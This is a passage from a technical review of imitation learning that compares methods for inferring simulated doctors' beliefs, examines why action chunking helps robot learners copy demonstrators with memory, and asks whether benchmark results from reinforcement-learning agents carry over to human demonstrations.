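Both doctors diagnose "healthy" after two negative results, but the first is satisfied with 69 percent confidence, while the second wants 90 percent and underestimates the test's error rate. The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the doctors' behavior. If the second doctor learned the real error rate and still wanted 90 percent confidence, they would need six negative results in a row instead of two. The first doctor already knows the error rate, so telling them would change nothing.

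Mixed results can help distinguish the doctors. One negative and one positive result cancel out for the unbiased doctor but leave the biased doctor 60 percent confident that the patient is healthy. If a doctor's choices are somewhat random, the biased doctor will therefore diagnose "healthy" slightly more often after such a pair than at the start.

### How INTERPOLE represents a doctor

Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining by Imitating*, simulated both kinds of doctor to test INTERPOLE. This method learns how a demonstrator's beliefs change with evidence, and at which beliefs the demonstrator switches from one action to another. The first part is Bayes' rule with unknown inputs:

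b_{t+1}(s′) ∝ Σ_s b_t(s) T(s, a_t, s′) O(z_t | a_t, s′)

Here b_t(s) is the probability that the doctor assigns to state s at step t, and O is the probability of seeing result z_t. T and O represent the doctor's own view of the disease and the test, and this view may be wrong.

The second part gives each action a a point μ_a in the space of beliefs, and makes an action more likely the closer the current belief is to its point:

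π(a | b) ∝ exp(−η ‖b − μ_a‖²)

The number η works like an inverse temperature. Two actions are equally likely at the belief halfway between their points, which don't have to be possible beliefs themselves. If "test again" is at 50 percent healthy and "diagnose as healthy" is at 130 percent, the doctor is more likely to diagnose than to test again once the belief passes 90 percent. The formula contains no reward, so the learner doesn't have to solve a difficult planning problem every time it adjusts its estimates.

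INTERPOLE looks for the values that best explain the recorded test results and actions together, so the same O has to explain both. When the doctor is biased, the test results pull the estimated miss rate towards the true 40 percent, while the doctor's decisions pull it towards 20 percent.

Hüyük and colleagues simplified the problem by treating T and η as known. For the biased doctor, they also fixed the starting belief, because the learner could confuse it with O. For example, a doctor who starts 67 percent sure the patient is healthy and reads the test correctly also reaches 75 percent after one negative result.

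### Similar predictions, different beliefs

They compared INTERPOLE with four other methods:

- A recurrent neural network that predicts actions from the history, without representing beliefs.
- A two-stage imitator that estimates the test's real properties first, then learns the points μ_a.
- A two-stage reward learner that also starts with the test's real properties, then infers a reward.
- A joint reward learner that estimates the test's properties and the reward together.

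The belief error is the KL divergence between the true and recovered beliefs, summed over the steps. The action error is the same calculation for the action probabilities. The stopping error compares when the doctor and the learner make a diagnosis. Belief and action errors are in thousandths:

| Doctor | Learner | Belief error | Action error | Stopping error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Recurrent network | – | 6.7 | 5.91 |
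| | Two-stage imitator | 42.7 | 47.9 | 6.34 |
| | Two-stage reward learner | 42.7 | 62.1 | 6.41 |
| | Joint reward learner | 26.1 | 2.1 | 5.42 |
| | INTERPOLE | 0.6 | 0.8 | 5.38 |
| Overweights the test | Recurrent network | – | 191.8 | 2.22 |
| | Two-stage imitator | 83.2 | 125.4 | 3.80 |
| | Two-stage reward learner | 83.2 | 144.0 | 3.46 |
| | Joint reward learner | 84.9 | 62.8 | 3.12 |
| | INTERPOLE | 3.8 | 1.8 | 2.14 |

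The joint reward learner and INTERPOLE's results on the unbiased doctor give the clearest evidence that a method can predict well while inferring the wrong beliefs. Their stopping errors are almost equal and their action errors are both tiny, but the reward learner's belief error is more than 40 times as large as INTERPOLE's.

Hüyük and colleagues show that, after two negative results, both INTERPOLE and the two-stage imitator correctly predict that the biased doctor will tend to stop and diagnose "healthy". INTERPOLE puts the doctor's confidence threshold at about 90 percent, which is correct, but the two-stage imitator puts it at about 70 percent. The imitator has learned the test's true accuracy, so its estimate of the threshold is the confidence that two negative results actually justify.

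The two-stage imitator also predicted the biased doctor less well overall, with an action error about 70 times INTERPOLE's. A sensitive enough measure of prediction could therefore have ranked INTERPOLE higher even without access to the doctor's beliefs. The recurrent network's stopping error was close to INTERPOLE's even though its action probabilities were the worst of all, so stopping error isn't sensitive enough. Much of the stopping error may come from the doctor's randomness, since INTERPOLE still had an error of 5.38 for the unbiased doctor when its action probabilities were almost exactly right.

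Hüyük and colleagues also applied the methods to records of 1,626 people in an Alzheimer's study, to predict whether a doctor would order an MRI scan. INTERPOLE's AUC was 0.60 and the recurrent network's was 0.61, but nobody could check the recovered beliefs. By INTERPOLE's estimates, 19 percent of the scans may have been unnecessary, because no result would have greatly changed the doctor's belief about whether the patient had normal cognition, mild impairment or dementia. One of the nine clinicians they surveyed pointed out that guidelines recommend MRI for excluding other causes of impairment. The model has no states for those causes, so it could label a scan unnecessary even if the scan excluded them as the doctor intended.

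### A rule about the last three tests

*POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) uses decision trees instead of beliefs to describe demonstrators. Each leaf gives an action and a short list of numbers that summarises the patient's history. The tree uses this summary at the next step, so its thresholds can change over time.

The simulated doctor treats a patient if any of the last three tests was positive. The training data covered 1,000 patients over nine steps, with ten irrelevant readings alongside each test result. POETREE, which learns a decision tree, predicted the doctor's actions with an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.98 for a recurrent network and 0.84 for INTERPOLE. Unlike the tree, the recurrent network doesn't provide a rule that a doctor could read.

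Pace and colleagues replaced the simple memory they used elsewhere in POETREE with a more complex one, because the simple memory was hard to train on this doctor's three-test rule. The tree that people read is a simplified version of the one POETREE learns. On the Alzheimer's records, this simplification lowered accuracy from 77.6 to 74.7 percent.

A model with beliefs can produce exactly the same decisions as this rule, although they say that INTERPOLE can't capture rules like it. For example, a doctor might think that healthy people never test positive, that half of ill patients test negative, and that half of ill patients recover between tests. After a positive result, this doctor is certain that the patient is ill. After one, two and three subsequent negative results, the belief falls to 33, 9 and 2 percent. If the doctor initially thinks illness is very unlikely and treats whenever the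 belief is above 5 percent, the doctor will follow the three-test rule.

INTERPOLE's low score must therefore have another cause. The irrelevant readings may have contributed, and so may the requirement that O fit the real test results as well as the doctor's actions. The implementation may also be responsible, since INTERPOLE's AUC on the Alzheimer's records was 0.60 in Hüyük and colleagues' tests but only 0.44 in Pace and colleagues' tests.

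### Checking a model before using it on people

Psychologists and neuroscientists also fit models to simulated subjects before they interpret data from real ones. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, recommend simulating choices with known parameters, fitting the model to those choices, and plotting the recovered values against the true ones. A weak correlation or a consistent bias suggests a bug in the code or an experiment that provides too little information.

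In the example, a simulated subject chooses between two slot machines that pay out 20 and 80 percent of the time. After each play, it moves its estimate of the chosen machine's value towards the payout by a fraction α of the difference, where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.2, a payout of 1 raises an estimate of 0.5 to 0.6. The subject then chooses by softmax with inverse temperature β.

Wilson and Collins ran this test 1,000 times with different values of α and β, simulating 1,000 choices each time. Recovery was fairly good overall, and best for both parameters when β was between 1 and 10. Larger values of β are hard to tell apart because they lead to nearly identical behaviour. For example, a subject who values the machines at 0.8 and 0.2 chooses the worse machine about once in 160,000 choices if β is 20, so 1,000 choices would almost never distinguish this subject from one with β =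 40.

They recommend testing the range of parameter values researchers expect to find in people. The tests of INTERPOLE were much narrower, with one unbiased doctor and one believed miss rate for the biased doctor. A fuller test would vary the miss rate, the threshold and the amount of randomness. It would also check whether errors in one estimate are correlated with errors in another, which would mean the parameters are trading off against each other.

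Parameter recovery also depends on the amount of data. *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* tested a six-parameter model. With 25,000 simulated trials per subject, every correlation between true and recovered values was above 0.97. With 200 trials, closer to what a person might complete, the correlation for one parameter fell to 0.85.

### Beliefs about an invisible firefly

*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) uses simulated agents to test a method intended for animals. The method assumes that an animal makes the best choices it can given its beliefs about the world, which may be wrong.

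In the task, a virtual firefly blinks briefly somewhere on the ground, and the agent has to travel to that spot and stop close to it to get a reward. There are no landmarks, so the agent has to work out its position from the apparent motion of the ground. The experimenter sees where the agent is, but not what it perceives or believes.

The method first trains a neural network to do the task under many parameter settings. The parameters describe how the agent thinks its movements work, how noisy its perception is, and what it finds rewarding. The network's input includes the agent's belief, which is its estimate of where things are and the uncertainty of that estimate. Given a recorded path, the method then searches for the parameters under which the agent's actions are most likely. It averages over 50 simulated sequences of perceptions because the real ones are unknown.

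The agent needs to chase fireflies at different distances because two different beliefs can produce the same behaviour at one distance. Suppose it always stops 1 metre short of a firefly 5 metres away. It may think it has travelled 25 percent further than it has, or it may think that stopping within 1 metre is close enough. With a firefly 10 metres away, an agent with the first belief would stop 2 metres short, while an agent with the second would still stop 1 metre short.

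With 500 trajectories of about 5 to 15 time points each, the recovered parameters closely matched the true ones. Kwon and colleagues didn't compare their method with others because they knew of none that solved the same problem. The method assumes that the agent plans well given its beliefs, which was true of the simulated agents, so the result is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone isn't enough to identify both a reward and a planner.

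### When the fitted model is wrong

Wilson and Collins call successful parameter recovery a "best-case scenario", because the processes behind real behaviour are probably much more complicated than any model. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* nevertheless uses good recovery from 200 simulated agents to justify applying the model to human data. Good recovery supports the fitting procedure, but only the human data can support the model.

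The doctor with the three-test rule shows how a fitted model can mislead. A researcher could simulate doctors with fading beliefs, confirm that the fitting procedure recovers their parameters, and then fit the same model to this doctor. The model could predict every decision and give a treatment threshold of 5 percent, even though the doctor has no beliefs about illness. Hüyük and colleagues similarly caution that INTERPOLE describes how someone is effectively behaving and doesn't identify their real intentions.

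Wilson and Collins suggest also simulating competing models, and redesigning the experiment if the models behave alike. Here, the researcher could tell the doctor that a new test often gives positive results for healthy people. A doctor who acts on beliefs should become less willing to treat after a single positive result, while one who follows the three-test rule would behave as before.

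## Scripted robot demonstrators with and without memory

Many robots that learn from human demonstrations carry out several actions before checking their cameras again, which researchers call action chunking. A typical learner uses the latest one or two camera images to predict the next 15 or so actions. Checking after every action would let the robot react quickly if something slipped, but it usually succeeds more often with chunking. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, note that some leading systems act for up to a second without checking.

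This is puzzling because robots that use other methods, such as reinforcement learning, tend to do best when they look as often as possible. One explanation is compounding error, since a learner that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to go wrong. Another is that people rely on memory that the learner lacks. (Slow computation can't be the whole reason, because the effect also appears in simulators that wait for the learner to finish computing.)

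An experimenter can test these explanations by writing a scripted demonstrator with or without memory.

### One script, two versions

In Zeng and colleagues' main task, a simulated robot has to assemble a table by picking up a table leg, inserting it into the table top and screwing it in. Their script moves through a series of stages, each with target positions for the arm.

The first version determines its stage from the current and previous simulation states, which technically gives it one step of memory. But the learner also receives the two latest frames, so the demonstrator is Markov with respect to the learner's observations.

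The second version adds three kinds of behaviour that depend on hidden information:

- A plan, chosen at the start of each episode, that shifts the arm's targets.
- Pauses of up to 16 steps before moving to the next stage.
- Up to three rounds of alignment moves, each lasting up to 10 steps, before it picks up or inserts the leg. Nothing in the two frames reveals how many rounds it has already done.

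Zeng and colleagues trained learners on 200 demonstrations from each version, and on 200 from a person steering the robot. Each learner was a diffusion policy that predicted 15 actions at a time, or 1.5 seconds of movement. They varied how many of those actions it carried out before observing again, from 1 to 15, and ran 500 test episodes at each setting for each saved model they tested.

The learner trained on the memoryless demonstrator did best when it carried out one action per observation, and its success rate mostly fell as that number rose. When it was trained on the demonstrator with memory, its success rate peaked at an intermediate number of actions, as it did with the human demonstrations.

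They found the same difference between human and memoryless demonstrators in three other simulated tasks:

| Task | Memoryless demonstrator | Demonstrations of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block to a target | Policy trained by reinforcement learning | 300 |
| Fit a gear onto a shaft | Script with a little random noise | 200 |
| Do any four of seven kitchen chores | Script | 581 |

These three comparisons are weaker evidence about memory, because a person and a program differ in many other ways. In the kitchen, the learner received the order of the chores when it learned from the script but not from people. The script chose the order at random beforehand, so if the learner hadn't received it, the order would have been a hidden plan.

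The table-assembly comparison is also partly confounded, because the added behaviours make the demonstrations more varied and probably longer, as well as more dependent on memory. An experimenter could separate these effects by keeping the added behaviours but showing the learner the hidden plan, the timer and the count. If memory is the cause, one action per look should then be best again.

### How a pause can trap a learner

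Suppose a demonstrator reaches a table leg, waits for nine steps and moves on the tenth. The images during the pause all look the same. A learner given only recent images can't determine how long it has waited, so at best it can match the demonstrator's frequencies by moving with 10 percent probability at each step.

It then waits nine steps on average, which is correct, but it waits exactly nine steps only 4 percent of the time (0.9⁹ × 0.1). It is still waiting after 30 steps in another 4 percent of cases (0.9³⁰). It can reproduce the pause exactly if, just before the pause, it predicts all ten actions and then carries them out without using new observations.

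Real learners can do much worse than this calculation suggests. In failures that Zeng and colleagues describe, each movement looked like something the demonstrator might do, but the sequence made no sense. They found that once a learner had repeated a cycle of movements, it was likely to keep repeating it. Some robots repeatedly hovered over the table leg and aligned the gripper until time ran out. In the kitchen, one headed for the light switch, changed course towards a knob and hit something.

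Looking less often makes such indecision rarer. If the robot looks every ten steps, and the timing of its looks is unrelated to what is happening, an ambiguous moment has a 1 in 10 chance of coinciding with a look. But the robot also reacts more slowly. When robots took many actions per look, most table-assembly failures happened because the leg missed its socket or the table top slid away during screwing. Robots that looked more often could usually correct these errors.

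### More data and corrections

If compounding error were the main reason for action chunking, reducing that error should strengthen the case for observing more often. Zeng and colleagues tried two ways of reducing it on the table task.

First, they varied the number of demonstrations from 100 to 1,000. With only 100, even the learner trained on the memoryless demonstrator did best with four actions per look, which supports the compounding-error explanation when data is scarce. Between 200 and 1,000, adding demonstrations shifted the advantage only slightly towards fewer actions per look, for both versions of the script.

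Second, they corrected the learner's mistakes with a version of DAgger. They ran the learner until it had failed 50 times, and a person marked where each attempt went wrong. The scripted demonstrator took over from there, and the learner trained on 40 of these corrections. They did this three times for each of five numbers of actions per look, starting from 200 demonstrations. The preference shifted slightly towards frequent looking with the memoryless demonstrator, but not noticeably with the one with memory.

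The corrections reduced basic errors such as missed insertions, but the repeated alignment moves remained. The corrections came from the same demonstrator, with the same hidden timer and count, so they were just as ambiguous as the original data.

A third test added random noise to the demonstrator's movements so that the learner would see more recoveries. The noise didn't clearly change the best number of actions per look, but Zeng and colleagues don't consider this a clean test, partly because the noise changes the states the demonstrator reaches. The later actions in a recorded sequence may therefore not be the right ones to follow the earlier ones.

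### Letting the learner see further back

If the learner's problem is missing history, giving it more history should also help. On the table task with 200 human demonstrations, a learner that saw two frames did best when it took six actions before looking again. With 16 or 20 frames, it did best when it took only one or two.

For the scripted demonstrator with memory, the results depended on the amount of data. With 200 demonstrations, learners with long histories still did relatively poorly when they carried out fewer than four actions per look. With 1,000 demonstrations, the best long-history learner carried out at most three actions per look and succeeded 93.2 percent of the time, while the best two-frame learner carried out six and succeeded 90.6 percent of the time. Chance could plausibly explain this gap with 500 test episodes each, especially since the researchers picked the best of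 many settings.

They also tested two tasks on real robots, using human demonstrations. One was to tip exactly one pill out of a bottle, and the other was to slide a slip of paper into a small bag without creasing it. These are the success rates over 20 trials:

| Task | Frames seen | 2 actions per look | 4 actions per look | 8 actions per look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
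| Pill | 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Pill | 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% |
| Paper slip | 2 | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Paper slip | 8 | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| Paper slip | 12 | 75% | 65% | 65% |

When the robot looked every two actions, going from two frames to eight raised its success rate by 40 percentage points on the first task and 25 on the second. The gain was smaller when each learner used its best setting. For the paper slip, the success rates were then 80 and 85 percent, a difference of one trial.

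The memory in the table-assembly script is a habit that the task doesn't require, but some other tasks can't be done without memory. *Chronos* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that lifts a cup, inspects it and puts it back. The scene looks almost the same before and after, but the robot should do different things next. Action chunking can't solve this if the inspection happened before the current sequence of actions began.

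Their learner, which keeps a running summary of the whole episode, succeeded 73.6 percent of the time on simulated tasks that need memory. π0.5, a much larger model that acts on the present observation, succeeded 11.2 percent of the time. The two models differ in many other ways, but another model with memory also did far better than π0.5, at 50.8 percent.

### When reacting makes errors worse

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain how action chunking can help even when memory plays no role. Their theory assumes that the demonstrator is deterministic and Markov and that the learner sees the full state.

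They assume that the effects of a disturbance fade if the robot doesn't react to it. Take two copies of the system that start at x₁ and x′₁ and receive actions u and u′. The assumption is that

‖x_t − x′_t‖ ≤ Cρ^(t−1) ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + C Σ_{k<t} ρ^(t−1−k) ‖u_k − u′_k‖

where C is a constant and ρ is less than 1. The older a difference in position or action is, the less it matters. Zhang and colleagues point out that robot arms often behave like this because the learner only chooses target positions, and a separate fast controller steers the arm towards them.

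A learner that responds wrongly to deviations can undo this natural stability. Suppose an arm's deviation from its intended path shrinks by 10 percent per step if left alone. The learner has seen few deviations in its training data, and its first action after each observation wrongly adds 20 percent of the current deviation. If it observes the arm at every step, the deviation grows by 10 percent per step and is 117 times as large after 50 steps. If it observes the arm every fifth step, one step of growth and four of shrinkage multiply the deviation by 1.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.72, so only 4 percent of it is left after 50 steps.

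Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently long sequences of actions prevent errors from growing exponentially under these conditions. If deviations instead grow when left uncorrected, as with a pole balanced on end, acting without new observations is dangerous. For such systems, they recommend adding noise to some of the demonstrator's movements and recording the actions it would have taken without the noise. The learner's training data then shows how the demonstrator recovers from small deviations.

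### Acting on old observations

A robot that uses action chunking to carry out ten actions per image makes fewer decisions, and it bases most of its actions on an old image. To separate these two effects, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested what they call delayed policies. These choose a new action at every step but always base it on the image from a fixed number of steps earlier.

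Old images can solve the problem of the pause. Suppose the learner acts on the image from ten steps ago, and that image shows the arm three steps away from the table leg. The arm must then have been waiting for seven steps. Because the pause lasts only nine steps, the image used during it always comes from before it began, so the learner can always determine when to move.

Lazzati and colleagues trained learners on 90 simulated tasks from Libero, a benchmark with 50 human demonstrations per task. The learners predicted people's actions best from an image ten steps old, and even an image 17 steps old was better than the current one. If people had decided using only the current image, the current image should have been at least as informative as any older one, so Lazzati and colleagues conclude that people depend on history. In one task, people paused as they grasped a drawer handle, and this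 was the only point where the learner using the current image predicted much worse than the one using a delayed image.

They also prove that delay alone can reduce compounding error. In an episode of H steps, a learner that acts on the current state can lose return in proportion to 2^H in the worst case. In smooth, deterministic environments, carrying out k actions per observation lowers this to (k + 1)^(H/k), if the learner can predict the demonstrator's actions that far ahead. With 20 steps and k = 10, this is 121 instead of about a million. Acting on the state from k steps earlier gives the same bound, so the learner doesn't need to make fewer decisions. Earlier states help because the learner has had less time to drift from the demonstrator's path.

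Delay didn't explain everything, however. These are the success rates on two groups of Libero tasks and on Tool Hang, a task from the robomimic benchmark:

| Method | Libero-90 | Libero-10 | Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the current image | 68.9% | 19.8% | 28.0% |
| Action chunking | 89.2% | 88.7% | 75.2% |
| Fixed delay | 94.0% | 86.8% | 51.6% |
| Random delay | 93.6% | 88.5% | 71.8% |
| Average over delays | 92.7% | 86.0% | 42.2% |

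A fixed delay was enough on Libero, but action chunking did much better on Tool Hang. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest of the benefit to "implicit ensembling". A learner trained to predict 20 actions from each image learns to predict the same action from the current image, the previous one, and so on. The errors in these predictions differ, so using several of them could be more reliable than always using one. To test this, they picked a random delay at each step and used the action predicted from the image from that many steps earlier. This did almost as well as action chunking on Tool Hang.

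It isn't clear why choosing a delay at random works. Averaging predictions over delays made them more accurate on held-out data across the four robomimic tasks, but on Tool Hang it succeeded far less often than choosing one delay at random. The random delay's success on that task therefore can't be due to more accurate average predictions, which are the usual reason ensembles help.

### Where the results conflict

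Zeng and colleagues find that taking one action per observation works best when the demonstrator has no memory and there is enough data. However, they report that Zhang and colleagues found a benefit from action chunking on Tool Hang with a deterministic, Markov demonstrator and full observation. Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference.

One is that the learner in that test had relatively little training data, which fits their own result with 100 demonstrations.

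The other is that the demonstrator succeeded only about 70 percent of the time, and the learner trained only on the successes. Filtering out failures can create a dependence on history. Suppose a demonstrator with no memory tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to push a peg in or wait, and the experimenter keeps only attempts in which it pushes within three steps. In the attempts kept, it pushes 57 percent of the time at the first step, 67 percent of the time at the second if it hasn't pushed yet, and 100 percent of the time at the third. The peg looks the same throughout, so the demonstrator's choices seem to depend on how many steps have passed.

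But this can't happen with a deterministic demonstrator whose state is fully visible to the learner. It takes the same action in a given state whether the attempt later succeeds or fails, so removing the failures doesn't make its actions depend on the past. If Zeng and colleagues' description of the test is right, the small amount of data is the more plausible explanation. (Their own memoryless demonstrators succeeded over 90 percent of the time, and they also kept only the successes.)

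Lazzati and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Zeng and colleagues' in another way. For each Libero task, Lazzati and colleagues measured how much the demonstrators depended on history. Their measure was how much better the best delayed policy predicted the demonstrators' actions than a policy using the current image. This measure correlated only weakly with how much action chunking improved success. On several tasks, action chunking helped a lot even though old images hardly improved the predictions.

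Compounding error may matter more on Libero because it has only 50 demonstrations per task. The measure could also miss important memory because it averages over all steps. A short pause at a drawer handle may barely change the average yet determine whether the robot opens the drawer. Zeng and colleagues changed the demonstrator within one task, while Lazzati and colleagues compared tasks that differ in many ways. Zeng and colleagues' result is therefore stronger evidence that memory can cause the effect, but it doesn't show how often memory is the main cause with human demonstrators.

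The two groups also disagree about showing the learner more history. Lazzati and colleagues say that learners given more history usually perform very poorly, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Zeng and colleagues got good results with up to 20 frames of history, but they mostly used at least 200 demonstrations, and in several tasks their network had separate parts for recent and older images.

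### How much data memory can require

Lazzati and Metelli prove that imitating a demonstrator with memory can require an exponential number of demonstrations. Their proof uses a task in which, roughly, a light shows five colours in a row, each chosen at random from ten, and the demonstrator then presses one of two buttons. The demonstrator follows a secret table that lists a button for every possible sequence of colours.

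There are 10⁵ = 100,000 sequences. Some come up more than once, so about 37 percent of the sequences have still not appeared after 99,999 demonstrations. The table is arbitrary, so the learner can only guess the button for a new sequence, and it guesses wrong half the time. It therefore presses the wrong button in about 18 percent of episodes. Each extra colour in the sequence multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by ten.

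For S states and H steps, the proof constructs a demonstrator whose distribution of trajectories a learner can't closely match from (S − 1)^(H−1) − 1 demonstrations. Knowing exactly how the environment works doesn't help, since the learner's only problem is the secret table.

Few people act as if they were following a hidden lookup table. A learner that considers simple rules can find one such as "press the left button whenever red has appeared" from a few examples. The hidden timers and counters in the table-assembly script are also simple, which may be why a learner given a long history did well with 1,000 demonstrations.

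The learner may also only have to match the demonstrator's distribution of returns, which is easier than matching whole trajectories. Lazzati and Metelli show that if the reward is known, the learner then needs to remember only the time step, the current state and the total reward so far. In the fruit world, a learner that kept count of its apples could match the wide spread of returns of the demonstrator that sticks with one button.

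### When more history misleads

A longer history also gives the learner more inputs that can predict the demonstrator's actions without causing them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) identified the problem of a learner relying on such inputs even though it sees everything the demonstrator sees.

Suppose a simulated driver waits at a red light for 50 steps, drives for 50 steps while the light is green, and repeats. The rule "repeat the previous action" predicts the driver's action correctly 98 percent of the time. A learner that can see its previous action may learn this rule more easily than it learns to recognise a small light in a large image. But a learner that follows this rule will never move if it starts at a red light.

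*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. A learner with this problem can still be highly accurate on held-out data, because the history in that data contains the driver's actions instead of the learner's. Scoring the learner only at the steps where the light changes would expose the problem, since this rule is wrong at every one of those steps.

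De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train policies that rely on different sets of inputs, then use interventions to find out which set is right. They tested it mainly in simplified environments with a misleading input added. The copycat paper deals only with the previous action, so its method is simpler and doesn't need to run the learner in the environment during training. *GABRIL* (2025) instead discourages the learner from relying on irrelevant parts of an image by using records of where people looked.

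Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't automatically avoid this problem. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which learners inferred a reward from people's preferences between trajectories. The learners confused causes with correlations even with many comparisons.

Zeng and colleagues may have run into causal confusion in one version of the block-pushing task, where success fell sharply as they showed the learner more frames. They suspect that the simulator's plain graphics made it worse, but they didn't test this. Their memoryless demonstrator for the same task would be a good way to test for causal confusion. It uses only information contained in two frames, so if a learner trained on it also did worse with a longer history, missing memory couldn't be the reason.

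## Whether results from trained agents hold for human demonstrators

Many imitation benchmarks use an agent trained by reinforcement learning as their only demonstrator. The experimenter trains the agent on the task's own reward, which is an easy way to get demonstrations.

Some learners only need to copy programs. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out that algorithmic experts are often slow or need a lot of memory, so a small network that imitates them can be easier to use. For such a network, recordings of the program are the real data. But if the learner is meant to copy people, the trained agent is a stand-in, and the results may not hold for human demonstrators.

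### How trained agents differ from people

A trained agent usually follows a single near-optimal policy, while human datasets often pool people with different skills and habits. For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) recorded six people using smartphones to steer simulated robot arms. In the Can task, which requires moving a drinks can from one bin to another, the two most experienced people took 143 steps on average, and the two least experienced took 304.

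The agent's network typically receives only the current state, so its policy is Markov, while a person's policy may not be. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* that people also stop to think, which can trap a learner in the same way as the scripted robot's pauses.

The agent's randomness comes from its training algorithm. Soft actor-critic, which both studies used to train agents, maximises the return plus α times a bonus for varied actions. Ideally, this gives a softmax policy with β = 1/α, so the amount of noise depends on α, which is meant to help the agent explore. The agent also draws new noise at every step, whereas a person's hand may drift in one direction for a while. Over ten steps with errors of about 1 mm each, independent errors add up to about 3 mm, but errors in the same direction add up to about 10 mm.

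Using trained agents also restricts the choice of tasks. Mandlekar and colleagues had five simulated tasks, and their reinforcement-learning algorithm could solve only the two easiest.

### Half a million adversarial imitators

Orsini and colleagues varied more than 50 design choices in adversarial imitation and trained over 500,000 learners on ten combinations of task and dataset. Each learner received 11 demonstrations that included only every twentieth step. Two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated five-fingered hand, had demonstrations from both a person and a trained agent.

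They rescaled returns as in DERAIL and averaged them over training, so faster learning earned a higher score. For each option, such as a particular reward formula, they drew the other settings at random and reported the 95th percentile of the scores. This is roughly the score a researcher could expect from the best of 13 random settings.

Some of the best options depended on who gave the demonstrations:

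| Design choice | Best with trained agents | Best with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Reward formula | log D − log(1 − D) | −log(1 − D) |
| What the classifier sees | States and actions, on most tasks | States without actions |
| How to stop the classifier overfitting | Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply its output can change | PUGAIL, which allows for some of the learner's behaviour being as good as the demonstrator's |

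Smaller classifiers and lower learning rates also worked better with the human data. Orsini and colleagues suggest that a classifier can overfit more easily to a person's quirks than to a trained agent's.

Bar charts show the size of the changes, but the text does not state it. The charts for the first two choices have scales from 0.5 to about 0.8, so the best and worst options appear to differ by at most 0.3, or 30 percent of the gap between a random policy and the demonstrator.

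The reward formula log D − log(1 − D) heavily penalises a learner for going where the demonstrator never went, while −log(1 − D) just doesn't reward it. If the classifier is almost sure that a state didn't come from the demonstrator, with D = 0.001, the first formula gives a reward of −6.9 and the second gives about 0. If the classifier is almost sure that the state did come from the demonstrator, with D = 0.999, both formulas give 6.9.

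This matters because the learners couldn't fully copy the person. The person decided when the task was finished and ended the recording, but each of the learner's episodes lasted exactly 200 steps. A learner that opened the door at step 120 had to spend 80 more steps somewhere, possibly in states the person never visited. Orsini and colleagues suspect that −log(1 − D) did better because its penalty for such states is limited. (The termination bias described earlier can't be the reason, since the learner couldn't change the length of an episode.)

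If they are right, the cause may be how the recordings ended rather than anything about human decisions. An experimenter could test this by letting the trained agent end its recordings early too. If −log(1 − D) then did best with the agent's data as well, the early endings would explain the change.

The return is also an imperfect score for the human data. The door task gives the highest reward when the door is fully open, but the human demonstrator may have stopped slightly before that. Orsini and colleagues caution that two tasks are too few to generalise from, but they still conclude that testing only on artificial demonstrations may favour algorithms that do poorly on human ones.

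### Machine and human data in robomimic

Mandlekar and colleagues introduced the robomimic benchmark and compared six algorithms on data from trained agents, proficient operators, and six people of mixed skill. These are the success rates, in percent, of behavioural cloning with and without memory and of BCQ, an offline reinforcement-learning method. BCQ learns from a fixed record that includes rewards, and tries to pick the best action among those the record makes plausible.

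| Task | Demonstrator | Cloning, no memory | Cloning, memory | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | Trained agents | 65.3 | 70.7 | 91.3 |
| | Proficient | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Can | Trained agents | 64.7 | 68.7 | 75.3 |
| | Proficient | 95.3 | 100 | 88.7 |
| | Mixed skill | 86.0 | 100 | 62.7 |
| Put a square nut on a rod | Proficient | 78.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 |
| | Mixed skill | 52.7 | 78.0 | 14.0 |
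| Pass a hammer between two arms | Proficient | 17.3 | 71.3 | 7.3 |
| | Mixed skill | 11.3 | 65.3 | 2.6 |
| Tool Hang | Proficient | 29.3 | 19.3 | 0 |

Memory added 4 to 5 points with the trained agents and as much as 54 with human demonstrators, but the largest gains came on tasks that had no data from trained agents. On Can, memory added 4.7 points with the proficient operator, only slightly more than the 4.0 with the trained agents, although the first gain couldn't have been larger because the score reached the maximum of 100. The table therefore doesn't separate the effect of human demonstrators from that of harder tasks.

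On Tool Hang, memory lowered the score of learners that received the exact positions of the objects. When learners received camera images instead, memory raised the success rate from 20.0 to 67.3 percent.

Some of the benefit of memory may come from pooling several people's data. On the nut task, memory added 5 points when the data came from one operator and 25 when it came from six. As with the pooled clinicians, recent behaviour can reveal which operator is in control. The network cleared its memory every ten steps, or half a second. That may be enough to distinguish a fast operator from a slow one, but not to retain information about a failed grasp from several seconds earlier. Mandlekar and colleagues found that a longer memory didn't help significantly.

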